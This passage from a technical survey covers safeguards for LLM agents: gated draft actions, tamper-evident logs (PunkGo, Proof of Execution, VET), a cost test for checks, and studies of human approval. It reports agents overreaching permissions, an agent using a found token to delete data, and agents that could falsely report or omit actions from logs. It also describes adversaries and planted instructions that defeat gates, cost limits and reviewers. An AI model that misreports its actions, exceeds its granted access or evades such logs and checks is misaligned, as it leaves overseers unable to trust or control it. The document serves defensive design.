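Summing these limits over the whole run cancels every intermediate V, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves V at the start, which is the solver's own total cost, plus the tolerances. The steps the solver chooses add nothing if it always plans to the same end point. If the estimate can be wrong by up to ε, each accepted prefix adds at most (2 + τ)ε, with one ε for each end of the prefix and τε for the tolerance.

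The tolerances can add up to more than τ. In the battery example, five accepted prefixes that start with remaining costs of $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 could add a total of $1.20, or 12% of the original $10.

### Six language models and a battery

Zhou and colleagues tested six language models on battery control, with 50 simulated runs each. None of the models had any training for the task. In the table, extra cost is relative to running the solver at every step:

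| Model | Direct runs with violations | Extra cost, direct | Extra cost with CGPA | Solver runs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42.1% | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35.3% | 6.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 34.9% | 3.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36.2% | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | Not comparable | 2.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | Not comparable | 3.2% | 66.7% |

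With CGPA, no model broke a constraint in any run. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model broke a constraint in 98% of its direct runs, but it cost only 3.2% more than the solver once its drafts had to pass the gate.

CGPA also checks cost because a safe draft can still be expensive. The four models without violations produced such drafts, and a verifier alone would have accepted them. In a separate test with drafts from a simple forecast, accepting every safe draft led to costs 44.5% higher than the solver's. Adding the value boundary reduced the excess to 0.6% and still avoided 60.4% of the solver runs.

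A draft can also do better than the solver, because the rule limits only extra cost. In one test, a small model drafted actions for 18 days from a season it had not been trained on, and the results cost less than the solver's on 15 of them. The fallback therefore has to be safe but does not have to be optimal.

### Power-plant scheduling

Skipping the solver saves more time when each run is slow. Zhou and colleagues' second main task was unit commitment (deciding which power plants to switch on or off) over 48 steps. With drafts from Qwen3-8B, CGPA was on average 2.96 times as fast as running the solver at every step, with 2.1% extra cost and no violations.

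That figure is the average of 50 speed-ups, apparently raised by a few very large ones. The total time for all 50 runs fell by a factor of 2.02. A simple rule that keeps the current plants running sped up the runs by a factor of 1.79 by either measure, at 1.5% extra cost. Its extra cost was at most 1.8% in any run, compared with 15.5% in the worst run with the language model. Most of the benefit therefore comes from skipping the solver, and the language model adds a smaller amount.

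### An adversary that knew the system

Zhou and colleagues also wrote an adversary that had access to the verifier, the value boundary and the solver, and made a new plan at every step to break constraints. It succeeded in all 100 battery runs and all 50 power-plant runs without the gate, and in none with it. CGPA rejected every draft and used the solver throughout, so the attack removed the whole speed-up.

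The cost limit is easier to attack. A second adversary proposed actions that were safe but as expensive as possible. On power-plant scheduling, an unrestricted version of this adversary exceeded the nominal cost limit in every prefix that CGPA accepted. The limit relies on the estimate being accurate in the states the system reaches. Zhou and colleagues measure the estimate's error beforehand on runs controlled by the solver, but an attacker's proposals can steer the system toward states that those runs rarely visit.

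The absence of violations follows from the design, much like Atomix's record with unsent emails. All the tests ran in simulation, and in most of them the verifier's simulator was exactly right. One battery test added random errors of up to 20% of the possible range to the verifier's predictions. There were still no violations, though CGPA avoided fewer solver runs. Random errors are a mild test, however, because a simulator that omits a constraint would approve the same unsafe action every time.

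### A fallback that always exists

The hardest assumption to meet is that the solver can always find a safe action. Control engineers face the same problem in the Simplex architecture, an older design for aircraft and other machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the architecture's parts as a powerful but unverified controller, a monitor that checks for imminent danger, and a backup controller that can take over. In one aircraft system, the backup is a fixed maneuver that rolls the plane and pulls it up.

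The backup has to take over early enough to keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, in which no rule is broken, from recoverable ones, in which the backup can also keep the system safe from then on. A car driving at 100 kilometers per hour ten meters from a wall is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

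The same can happen in power-plant scheduling. Suppose a draft switches off a plant that then has to stay off for eight hours. The shutdown breaks no rule at that moment, but if demand later exceeds what the other plants can supply, the solver has no safe action left. The verifier must therefore reject the shutdown when the model proposes it. CGPA's proof assumes that a safe action exists in every state the system can reach, including states an attacker has chosen to try to leave the solver without one.

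Engineers can prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, but this is difficult when the controller is complex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

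The trusted core also includes the underlying software. *S3A* (2012) notes that the Simplex guarantee depends on the operating system, and describes a version that moves the backup and switching logic to a separate chip. With CGPA, an agent could get any action approved if it could edit the simulator or the constraints.

### Which agent tasks qualify

A task therefore needs an exact rule for what is safe, a simulator that correctly predicts each action's effects, and a safe fallback in every state the agent can reach. Batteries, heating systems and power plants come close to meeting these requirements, because their constraints are numerical and their behavior is well understood. Assigning computing jobs to machines with fixed memory should qualify too, since a job that doesn't fit can usually wait.

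The invoice agent meets the conditions for a narrow guarantee. It has an exact rule that the account must be on file and the amount must be within the purchase order. Predicting the new balance takes one subtraction, and the fallback is to leave the payment in the queue for a person. But the guarantee covers only that rule, not whether the supplier did the work.

Speculative execution is less suited to repairing live cloud services. STRATUS has to make a repair to find out whether it helps, because nobody has an exact simulator of a large running system, and after a total crash there may be no working fallback. Email is also a poor fit. An agent can usually decline to send a message, but no exact rule separates harmful messages from harmless ones, and no simulator reliably predicts how the recipient will react.

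In trading, even doing nothing can be unsafe. An arbitrage bot on Polymarket that has bought two of the three shares it needs is already exposed to a loss. If nobody will sell the third at a reasonable price, the bot has no safe action left. To prevent this, the verifier would have had to reject the first purchase unless all three were certain to go through.

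## Tamper-evident logs of what agents did

A company whose agent pays suppliers may later have to show an auditor or a court what the agent did. The company's own log is weak evidence unless it is tamper-evident.

Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a log's entries. Outsiders also need to know whether the log is complete and whether its entries are true, and somebody has to read it. Those three things depend on the rest of the system.

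### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 3, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. Updating the stored hash changes entry 4's own hash, so a forger has to rewrite every later entry, which a computer can do in moments. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the company has kept a copy of the latest hash. That copy also shows whether anyone has deleted entries from the end, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

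Checking a chain means going through it entry by entry. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root
            /            \
         1–4              5–8
        /   \            /   \
     1–2     3–4      5–6     7–8
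     / \     / \      / \     / \
    1   2   3   4    5   6   7   8
```

The log computes eight hashes for the entries, then four, two and one for the levels above, for a total of 15. Changing entry 3 changes the hashes marked 3, 3–4 and 1–4, as well as the root.

Suppose entry 5 records a payment of $4,200, and the supplier has that entry and a trusted copy of the root. The supplier can check that the entry is in the log with an inclusion proof, which consists of hashes 6, 7–8 and 1–4. The supplier hashes entry 5, combines the result with 6 to get 5–6, combines that with 7–8 to get 5–8, and combines that with 1–4 to compute a root. If this root matches the trusted copy, the entry is in the log. The check takes four hash computations, and the supplier doesn't have to see the other entries.

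A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The saved root is the hash 1–4, so the auditor needs only the hash 5–8 from the log. The auditor combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If someone has changed entry 3 since the root was saved, no hash will connect the saved root to the new one.

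If the auditor saved the root at six entries, the consistency proof takes three hashes. The auditor uses the hashes covering entries 1–4 and 5–6 to reproduce the old root, then adds the hash covering 7–8 to compute the new one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the general limit for n entries as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. An inclusion proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, which for a million entries is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash.

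### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these proofs concerns the certificates that websites present to browsers. A certificate states that a certain key belongs to, for example, a bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and an authority that makes a mistake may give an impostor a certificate for the bank's address. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which the bank can discover this:

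1. The certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp.
2. A browser can refuse any certificate that comes without such a timestamp.
3. The bank, or a monitoring service, regularly downloads the new entries and looks for certificates that the bank never requested.
4. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can demand an inclusion proof. If the log cannot supply one, the timestamp is evidence against it.

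The logs help the bank find a bad certificate and have it revoked, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one. According to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), the system protects billions of certificates.

A dishonest log can still show different histories to different people. It might show browsers a version with the impostor's certificate and show the bank a version without it. Each version would be a valid tree, and every proof within it would pass. To catch this, people who rely on the log have to compare the signed roots they received. If two roots for the same number of entries differ, their signatures prove that the log issued contradictory histories. If the numbers of entries differ, the monitors can ask for a consistency proof, which the log cannot produce. To avoid detection, the log would have to keep the two groups from comparing roots indefinitely, because no later root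 can be consistent with both versions.

Laurie and colleagues do not include these comparisons in their protocol, and they advise treating each log as a trusted third party until mechanisms for comparing roots exist. An agent's log has the same weakness, and there are usually far fewer people who might compare its roots.

### PunkGo records what agents report

Zhang's system, PunkGo, uses a Merkle tree to log the actions of agents on a personal computer. Agents submit their actions to an ordinary program that Zhang calls a kernel, and only the kernel can write to the log. Before adding an entry, the kernel checks whether the agent may act on that target and has enough "energy", a budget that limits how much it can do. The user can also require approval for certain actions. The kernel then adds the entry to the tree and returns a receipt with the entry's hash. It can also export signed roots.

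The agent runs each command itself, not through the kernel, and then reports hashes of the input and output along with an exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded. The kernel checks that the report has the right format, but not that the hashes belong to real files or that the command ran. An agent could delete a folder and report that it had listed the contents, and the log would preserve the false report.

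The agent could also report nothing. Zhang proves a completeness property, but it covers only actions that an agent submits and that pass the permission and energy checks. Preventing the agent from bypassing the kernel requires a sandbox, which PunkGo does not include.

PunkGo also doesn't log rejected actions, so an agent can try to open 500 forbidden files and leave no trace in the log. In the published sequence of steps, the kernel rejects a forbidden target before deducting any energy, though Zhang argues that such attempts use up the agent's energy.

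Zhang tested each of PunkGo's five guarantees. In the tampering test, the program logged five actions, and Zhang changed the third directly in the database. That action's inclusion proof no longer matched the original root. In another test, a separate verifier accepted all ten proofs it received. These tests show that the tree works, but they do not cover an attacker with administrator rights, who could edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. Only a root stored elsewhere would reveal this, and PunkGo does not yet publish its roots anywhere.

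PunkGo is a proof of concept for one user on one machine. Its kernel takes a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to log an action and handles about 400 actions per second. At 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof has 14 hashes and takes 19 milliseconds to generate. A test with 100,000 entries proved impractical because the program reloads all the hashes for each new entry.

### Completeness depends on who holds the credentials

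No hash can reveal an action that never reached the log. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, therefore build completeness into the path that every action has to take. Their design has four parts:

- The Planner, usually a language model, proposes actions. The design does not trust it.
- The Gateway compares each proposal with a contract, which lists what the agent may do and for how long, and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
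- The Effector carries out allowed actions. It alone has the credentials to make lasting changes.
- The Recorder adds each event to a hash chain and signs it, including the Gateway's refusals.

The completeness argument depends on three assumptions. First, only the Effector's credentials can make a lasting change within a declared boundary. Second, the Effector sends an entry to the Recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgment before every change. Third, only the Recorder can use its signing key.

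Now take any change within the boundary. The Effector must have made it, since no other credentials work. The Effector must have had an acknowledgment first, and only the Recorder could have signed it. The log therefore contained an entry before the change took place. In Rhodes and Kang's notation, for every change m there is an entry e with

Seal(e) < Commit(m)

The first assumption is the hard one to satisfy. For the invoice agent, the bank would have to accept payment orders only under a single key that no one but the Effector holds. If a manager could still pay through the bank's website, those payments would not appear in the log. PocketOS had the same kind of gap, because its agent found a working token in a file, and an Effector would not have recorded the deletion that followed.

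The Effector also has to work correctly. If a bug makes it log a payment of $420 but send $4,200, the log records the payment with the wrong amount. The Effector, the Gateway and the Recorder all belong to the trusted core. A company that runs all three can still rewrite its own log, so the design protects the company from its agent more than it protects outsiders from the company.

Rhodes and Kang show what these assumptions are worth with a limit on the probability that an attacker produces a record that passes every check although the system broke one of its guarantees:

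P ≤ δ + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

δ is the chance of breaking the signatures or hashes, which is negligible. ε₁ is the chance that a change escapes the log, ε₂ that an action depends on an undeclared input, and ε₃ that the Recorder's clock runs backwards. If there is a 1% chance that someone else has a working credential, the limit cannot fall below about 1%, however strong the cryptography is. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate ε₁, ε₂ or ε₃.

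A separate program checks that each finished record has a valid contract, a Gateway approval for every change, no changes after a refusal, an unbroken chain, and inputs that match the ones saved for a replay. If a record passes, the Gateway signs a certificate for it.

The researchers tried 10,000 attacks that skipped the Gateway and 10,000 that replaced, reordered or deleted events. The program rejected them all and accepted every unmodified record. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from the design. The attacks that skipped the Gateway also left an event in the log for the program to find. The researchers did not test the harder case of a change made with stolen credentials and never logged.

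The checks add about 2.7 milliseconds per run. That is 65.9% of a minimal task that takes 4.1 milliseconds, but 4.4% of a batch of 50 parallel tasks. Either delay is negligible compared with a language model's reply, which often takes seconds. A typical record of eight events takes 1.1 kilobytes compressed, although saving the documents and tool replies needed for a replay can add 10 to 100 times as much. The system is a prototype on a single machine.

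### Logging before and after the action

PunkGo's agents report a command after running it, while Proof of Execution logs a change before making it. The order matters most when something goes wrong between the two steps:

| Event | Entry before the payment | Report after the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes between the two steps | An entry, and perhaps no payment | A payment and no entry |
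| The log is unavailable | No payment | A payment and no entry |
| The agent wants to hide the payment | An entry, if only the Effector can pay | A payment and no entry |

A log entry without a payment is a better error than a payment without an entry, because an investigator can ask the bank whether an order with that number arrived. A payment without an entry may go unnoticed until someone compares the log with the bank statement. Databases write to their write-ahead logs first for a similar reason.

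A log entry written before an agent acts records only what the agent intends to do. A bank, for example, may reject the agent's order, or its reply may get lost. The log therefore needs a second entry with the outcome, and the system should raise an alert if that entry is still missing after a few minutes.

The order also affects human approval. PunkGo writes an approval request to the log before it accepts a risky action, which works well for actions the agent has not yet taken. But a report about a command must include the exit code, so the command has apparently already run by the time the kernel requests approval.

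### Evidence from the other end of the connection

Showing that a log entry is true requires evidence that the agent's side could not have invented. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) presents VET, a framework that obtains such evidence for calls to outside services. The untrusted party is the host, the company that runs the agent's software, which might replace the model's answer with its own and present it as the agent's decision. Grigor and colleagues cite cases of developers who impersonated their own agents for profit.

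Each agent in VET has an identity document. It names the model, the tools, and the method for checking each of them, and its hash serves as the agent's ID. For calls that contain secrets, the method is a Web Proof:

1. The host opens an encrypted connection to the model's provider together with a notary, an independent server. Neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The host sends the prompt and receives the answer. The notary can't read either.
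3. The notary signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole exchange.
4. The host publishes the parts that matter and hides others, such as its API key. Anyone can check them against the notary's signature.

The identity document also fixes how the software turns the agent's history into a request and extracts the decision from the reply, so a reader can check those steps too. The provider doesn't have to change anything, but the reader has to trust the provider's answer and the notary. A host that secretly controlled the notary could obtain a signature for a conversation that never took place.

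For public data such as prices, VET can use a relay inside trusted hardware. The relay passes on the request and signs the exchange. This is faster, but it exposes the text to the relay.

In Grigor and colleagues' tests, the relay added at most about 20% to the time of a call. A Web Proof added 16% to 77% to the time of the first message in a conversation. The added time then grew because each new request contained the whole conversation so far. A message to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds without a proof. With a proof, the first message took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6 seconds. Across five models, the 32nd message with a proof took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as an ordinary call. The researchers suggest summarizing older messages to limit this growth.

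They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which fetches prices through the relay and gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 with a Web Proof. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay also handled the model's calls. That is fast enough for an agent that trades every few hours, but far too slow for trading in the last seconds of Polymarket's five-minute markets. VeriTrade is a demonstration, and VET is still a research prototype.

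VET does not guarantee a complete record. The host could ask the model for a decision ten times and publish only the one it prefers, and the published exchange would still be genuine. The host can also delay a decision or present an old one again, because the proofs do not guarantee freshness.

| | PunkGo | Proof of Execution | VET |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Actions that agents report | Decisions and changes | Calls to models and tools, with replies |
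| Who signs | The kernel | The Gateway and the Recorder | The notary or the trusted hardware |
| Whom a reader has to trust | The kernel and the computer's administrator | The Gateway, Effector and Recorder, and whoever guards the credentials | The notary or chip maker, and the outside services |
| Are omissions possible? | Yes, if the agent does not report | Only outside the boundary or with leaked credentials | Yes, the host chooses what to publish |
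| Are false entries possible? | Yes, the kernel does not check reports | Yes, if the Effector is faulty | Yes, if an outside service returns false data |

The designs could complement each other. The Effector could send each payment order through a Web Proof and log the bank's signed reply as the outcome. The log would then contain an entry for every payment and independent evidence of the bank's reply.

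### Somebody has to read the log

Certificate Transparency works partly because the people who read its logs have a reason to check them and can do so easily. A bank, for example, knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot any it didn't. Few people have a similar reason to check an agent's log, and the user of a personal agent may be the only person who ever sees it.

Software can check some of the logs automatically. In Proof of Execution, the scheduler can hold back the next task until the previous one has a valid certificate, so a faulty record stops the work before any audit. But this only checks whether the agent stayed within its contract. Rhodes and Kang point out that if the contract permits harmful actions, the records of those actions will still be valid.

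For payments, the most useful check is probably to compare the log with the bank statement every day. A payment that appears only on the statement is missing from the log, while one that appears only in the log is either a false entry or a payment that failed. This check works with any of the three designs because the bank keeps its own records independently. Deleted files and changed settings are harder to check because often no one else has a record of them.

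### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, a system's provider and the organization using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. Providers must also give authorities access on request.

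These duties do not apply yet. In February 2026, Zhang gave their starting date as August 2, 2026, but an amending law has since postponed it. Cooley, another law firm, reports that the amending law took effect on July 27. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now gives a starting date of December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and August 2, 2028, for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 12 would not apply to it.

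Article 12 does not require tamper evidence, and neither do the articles on keeping logs and giving authorities access to them, so an ordinary text file would satisfy their wording. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorized outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This may require some protection of the logs, but not against edits by the provider itself.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes two draft technical standards that could add detail. The drafts call for rules on who may read, write or delete logs, for secure storage and backups, and for third parties to protect the integrity of logs they receive. The summary mentions neither hash chains nor Merkle trees. Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

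Data protection law may also require a company to delete personal data, which seems incompatible with a log that nobody can alter. Zhang proposes encrypting each entry and building the tree from the encrypted text. Destroying the key would make the entry unreadable but leave its hash in place, so every proof would still work. PunkGo does not do this yet.

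## Which actions belong on which layer

The systems described so far sort actions differently. Atomix sorts them by what someone could do about the effect afterwards, while Cordon holds everything that would leave the machine. STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo. Replit lets its agent change the development database but not the live one.

These rules can lead to different decisions about the same action. If an agent is booking a hotel room, Atomix reserves it early, which may keep other guests from booking it for a while. Cordon delays the booking, so the traveler may lose the room. A general rule requires weighing such harms, but some actions should wait regardless of the result.

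### Three conditions for running early

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a strict starting point. In speculative execution, a step may run early on a guessed input if it meets at least one of three conditions:

1. It has no side effects, like a price lookup.
2. It is idempotent, meaning that the wrong call and the corrected call together leave the same final state as the corrected call alone. An example is a write to a record with a fixed ID, where the second write replaces the first.
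3. The system stages its effect until the guess has passed a check.

A step that fails all three, such as charging a card, has to wait however much time an early start would save. Only the remaining steps go through a cost calculation. The system starts them early if

P · L − (1 − P) · C ≥ (1 − α) · C

where P is the chance that the guess is useful, L is the dollar value of the time saved, and C is the price of the tokens. The operator sets α between 0 (save money) and 1 (save time).

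Suppose a guess is right half the time and saves ten seconds, worth about 28 cents, for an analyst who earns $100 an hour. If the tokens cost 2 cents, the left side is about 13 cents and the right side is at most 2 cents. The formula would give the same answer for a search and for a card charge because it counts only wasted tokens as a loss, so the three conditions have to come first.

The second condition is easy to misread because engineers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPECMEM* that deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. Fareed's narrower definition excludes deletion because deleting the right file later does not bring back the wrong one. Even a harmless-looking overwrite can cause trouble if another program reads the wrong value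 before it is corrected.

### The price of waiting

SPECMEM is a system that stores each user's past tool calls and uses them as drafts for new ones. Song and colleagues simulated what happens if such drafts run before the main model has confirmed them. They used 14 tools with irreversible effects, such as moving money, and 7 safe tools. Each stream had 400 calls, 45% of them to the unsafe tools. The draft was always the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant a different object. The averages over five streams were:

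| Policy | Wrong irreversible executions | Early runs without irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run every accepted draft | 124 | 255 |
| Run an unsafe draft only if it closely matches the request | 40 | 244 |
| Never run an unsafe tool early | 0 | 214 |

The strictest policy delayed about 41 correct calls per stream, but those calls still ran once the model had confirmed them. Its result of zero follows from the design.

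In replays with a real model, the middle policy would still have run 33% to 60% of the wrong drafts at a similarity threshold of 0.9, and some wrong drafts scored as high as 0.9995 out of 1. A request to pay one supplier looks very much like a request to pay another, so a close match is weak evidence that the payment is right. The strict policy depends on correct labels, however, and in the Atomix tests a single wrong label removed most of the protection.

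### An expected-cost test

In speculative execution, the check comes anyway and the only question is whether to wait for it. More often, a company has to decide whether a check is worth paying for. The following test is an illustration. Let e be the chance that an action is wrong, s the share of wrong actions that the check catches, L the loss that remains after the best available undo, and K the cost of the check and the delay. Check first if

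e · s · L > K

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens, and the catch rate and review time below come from the best one. The other figures, including the reviewer's wage of $60 an hour, are invented.

| | Edit to a file under version control | $5,000 instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (e) | 5% | 0.5% |
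| Share caught (s) | 76% | 76% |
| Loss after undo (L) | $2 | $5,000 |
| Expected saving (e · s · L) | $0.08 | $19.00 |
| Review, 33 seconds | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Delay | $0 | $1.00 |
| Result | Run at once | Check first |

The edit is ten times as likely to be wrong as the transfer, but fixing it costs almost nothing. If the file had no other copy and losing it cost $100, the expected saving would rise to $3.80 and the edit would be worth checking too. The transfer would be worth checking even if only one in 2,450 were wrong. If the company could usually recover 90% of a mistaken payment, the expected saving from checking the transfer would fall to $1.90, barely more than the check costs.

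A program that compares the account number with the supplier file costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so it is worth running on practically every transfer. Weighing a check's cost against its benefit matters mainly for expensive checks, such as review by a person.

### Why averages fail against an adversary

With the figures for the transfer, a review saves more than it costs only for payments above about $408. A company might therefore let payments of up to $400 go out unreviewed. If 0.5% of them were wrong at random, the company would lose about $2,000 on 1,000 payments of $400. But an attacker who can steer the agent with a planted instruction could send all 1,000 to one account and take $400,000. The attacker targets these payments because nobody reviews them, so the error rate that justified the exemption no longer applies. If the company reviews some payments, the attacker can choose errors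 that reviewers tend to miss.

Honest mistakes can also cluster. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a June 2026 newsletter article by fintechpov, discusses budgeting for agent errors as companies budget for fraud. Such budgets work when losses are independent, but an agent that has looked up one wrong address may use it for every later payout.

Reassuring overall figures have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible, based on a model's classification of each call. That is still about 8,000 calls, and a company's bill-paying agent will make irreversible calls at a far higher rate.

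The cost test therefore needs a limit that does not depend on an estimate of the error rate. The company could allow $1,000 a day in unreviewed payments and send everything beyond that to a reviewer. The attacker in the example would then get $1,000 on the first day instead of $400,000. The limit has to apply to the combined payments of all the company's agents, or an attacker could split the theft among them. The agents also must not be able to change the running total.

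### Is reversibility the right line?

Sorting actions only by whether they can be undone would hold back some harmless actions and run some that could be ruinous. Adding a routine entry to a tamper-evident log can't be undone, but it does no harm. A database migration, which changes a database's structure, often comes with a script that reverses it. If the migration removes a column, though, the script can restore the column but not the data that was in it. Even when the reversal is perfect, a shop may already have lost three hours of sales.

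This objection rules out a yes-or-no label but not the cost test, because L includes any harm that occurs before the undo and any that remains after it. L is close to zero for the log entry and large for the migration. fintechpov also treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how likely recovery is, how long it takes and what it costs.

The loss also depends on the action's target. The same delete command can remove a scratch file or a customer table, so labeling only the tool is too coarse. Even writing a log entry can be harmful, depending on its contents. A customer's password would be a lasting problem in a log that nobody can edit.

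The sort can then follow four questions, where the first "yes" decides:

1. Does the action expose a secret, or change what the agent may do later or how anyone checks it? Then it waits for a check, whatever the cost test gives.
2. Can the system run the action on a private copy or hold its effect? Then the agent can proceed at once, and the check comes before the release.
3. Does the cost test favor running without a check, and is the total still under the limit? Then the action can take effect at once.
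4. Could waiting do more harm than a mistake? Then a narrow emergency measure may run, if a person has approved it in advance.

Everything else waits for a check.

### Secrets, permissions and memory

Reading a password has no side effects in Fareed's sense, but the agent cannot unread it and could reveal it in any later message. Developers seem to treat sensitive data differently from other data an agent might read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 98.1% of the software practitioners surveyed were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, yet 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. It is safest to have a separate program use the password on the agent's behalf. If the agent has already seen the password, replacing it is a form of compensation, but it only prevents future uses of the old one.

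An administrator can withdraw a permission, but by then the agent may have used it to do something that nobody can undo. A broad grant also makes later checks less useful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped it. A safer system would grant only the access needed for the task and let it expire.

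According to *Always-On Agents*, a preference stored in an agent's memory can silently fill in the inputs of a later tool call, and an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. Suppose an agent reads a fraudulent invoice and saves the note "this supplier has changed banks". Saving the note moves no money, but a month later the agent may treat it as fact in another task. New memories should therefore start on the provisional layer, with a record of their source, and should never count as permission. A new tool needs a stricter check than a new memory because it adds to what the agent can do.

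### Many small actions and emergencies

A series of actions can be harmful even if each one passes the cost test. fintechpov gives the example of an agent that buys data from online services for tiny sums. It pays for current price data but receives old data that looks the same, so it keeps paying. No single payment is large enough to raise an alarm. A spending limit caps the loss, but the agent would also need to check some results against a second source before buying more.

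In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than acting wrongly. If a thief is moving $10,000 a minute out of a company's accounts and a manager takes ten minutes to respond, the delay costs $100,000. But an attacker could fake an emergency to avoid the approval check. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance on a few emergency measures that only contain the damage. For example, it might let the agent freeze outgoing payments for 30 minutes, or longer if a person extends the freeze. Moving the money to a "safe" account would still need approval, because a thief could request that transfer to steal it.

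The freeze can also cause harm, such as late wages, so the agent should not be able to repeat it indefinitely. The rules for FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, similarly let a bank take extra time over a payment it suspects is fraudulent, as PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reported in 2022.

### How carefully people approve

People approve nearly everything that agents ask for, even though a person is the obvious choice for committing a risky action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but an experiment gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about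 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the reviewer, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But other studies also found weak scrutiny. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. Users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

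Asking people to write rules in advance did not stop agents from overreaching. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, participants approved 133 themselves.

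Better information helps more. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
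| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing looks wrong in the short description. The last screen shows that the attachment contains data from the raw rows. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the gap between the first and the last is large. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, though they had only 12 decisions to make.

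### Rule, second model or person

Exact rules should decide every action they can, because they take little compute and remain reliable over many decisions. A second model can handle the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a division. File reads, searches, and edits inside the project, which version control can restore, run immediately. Nearly everything else goes to a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so the agent cannot argue for its action and a planted instruction cannot reach the reviewing model directly.

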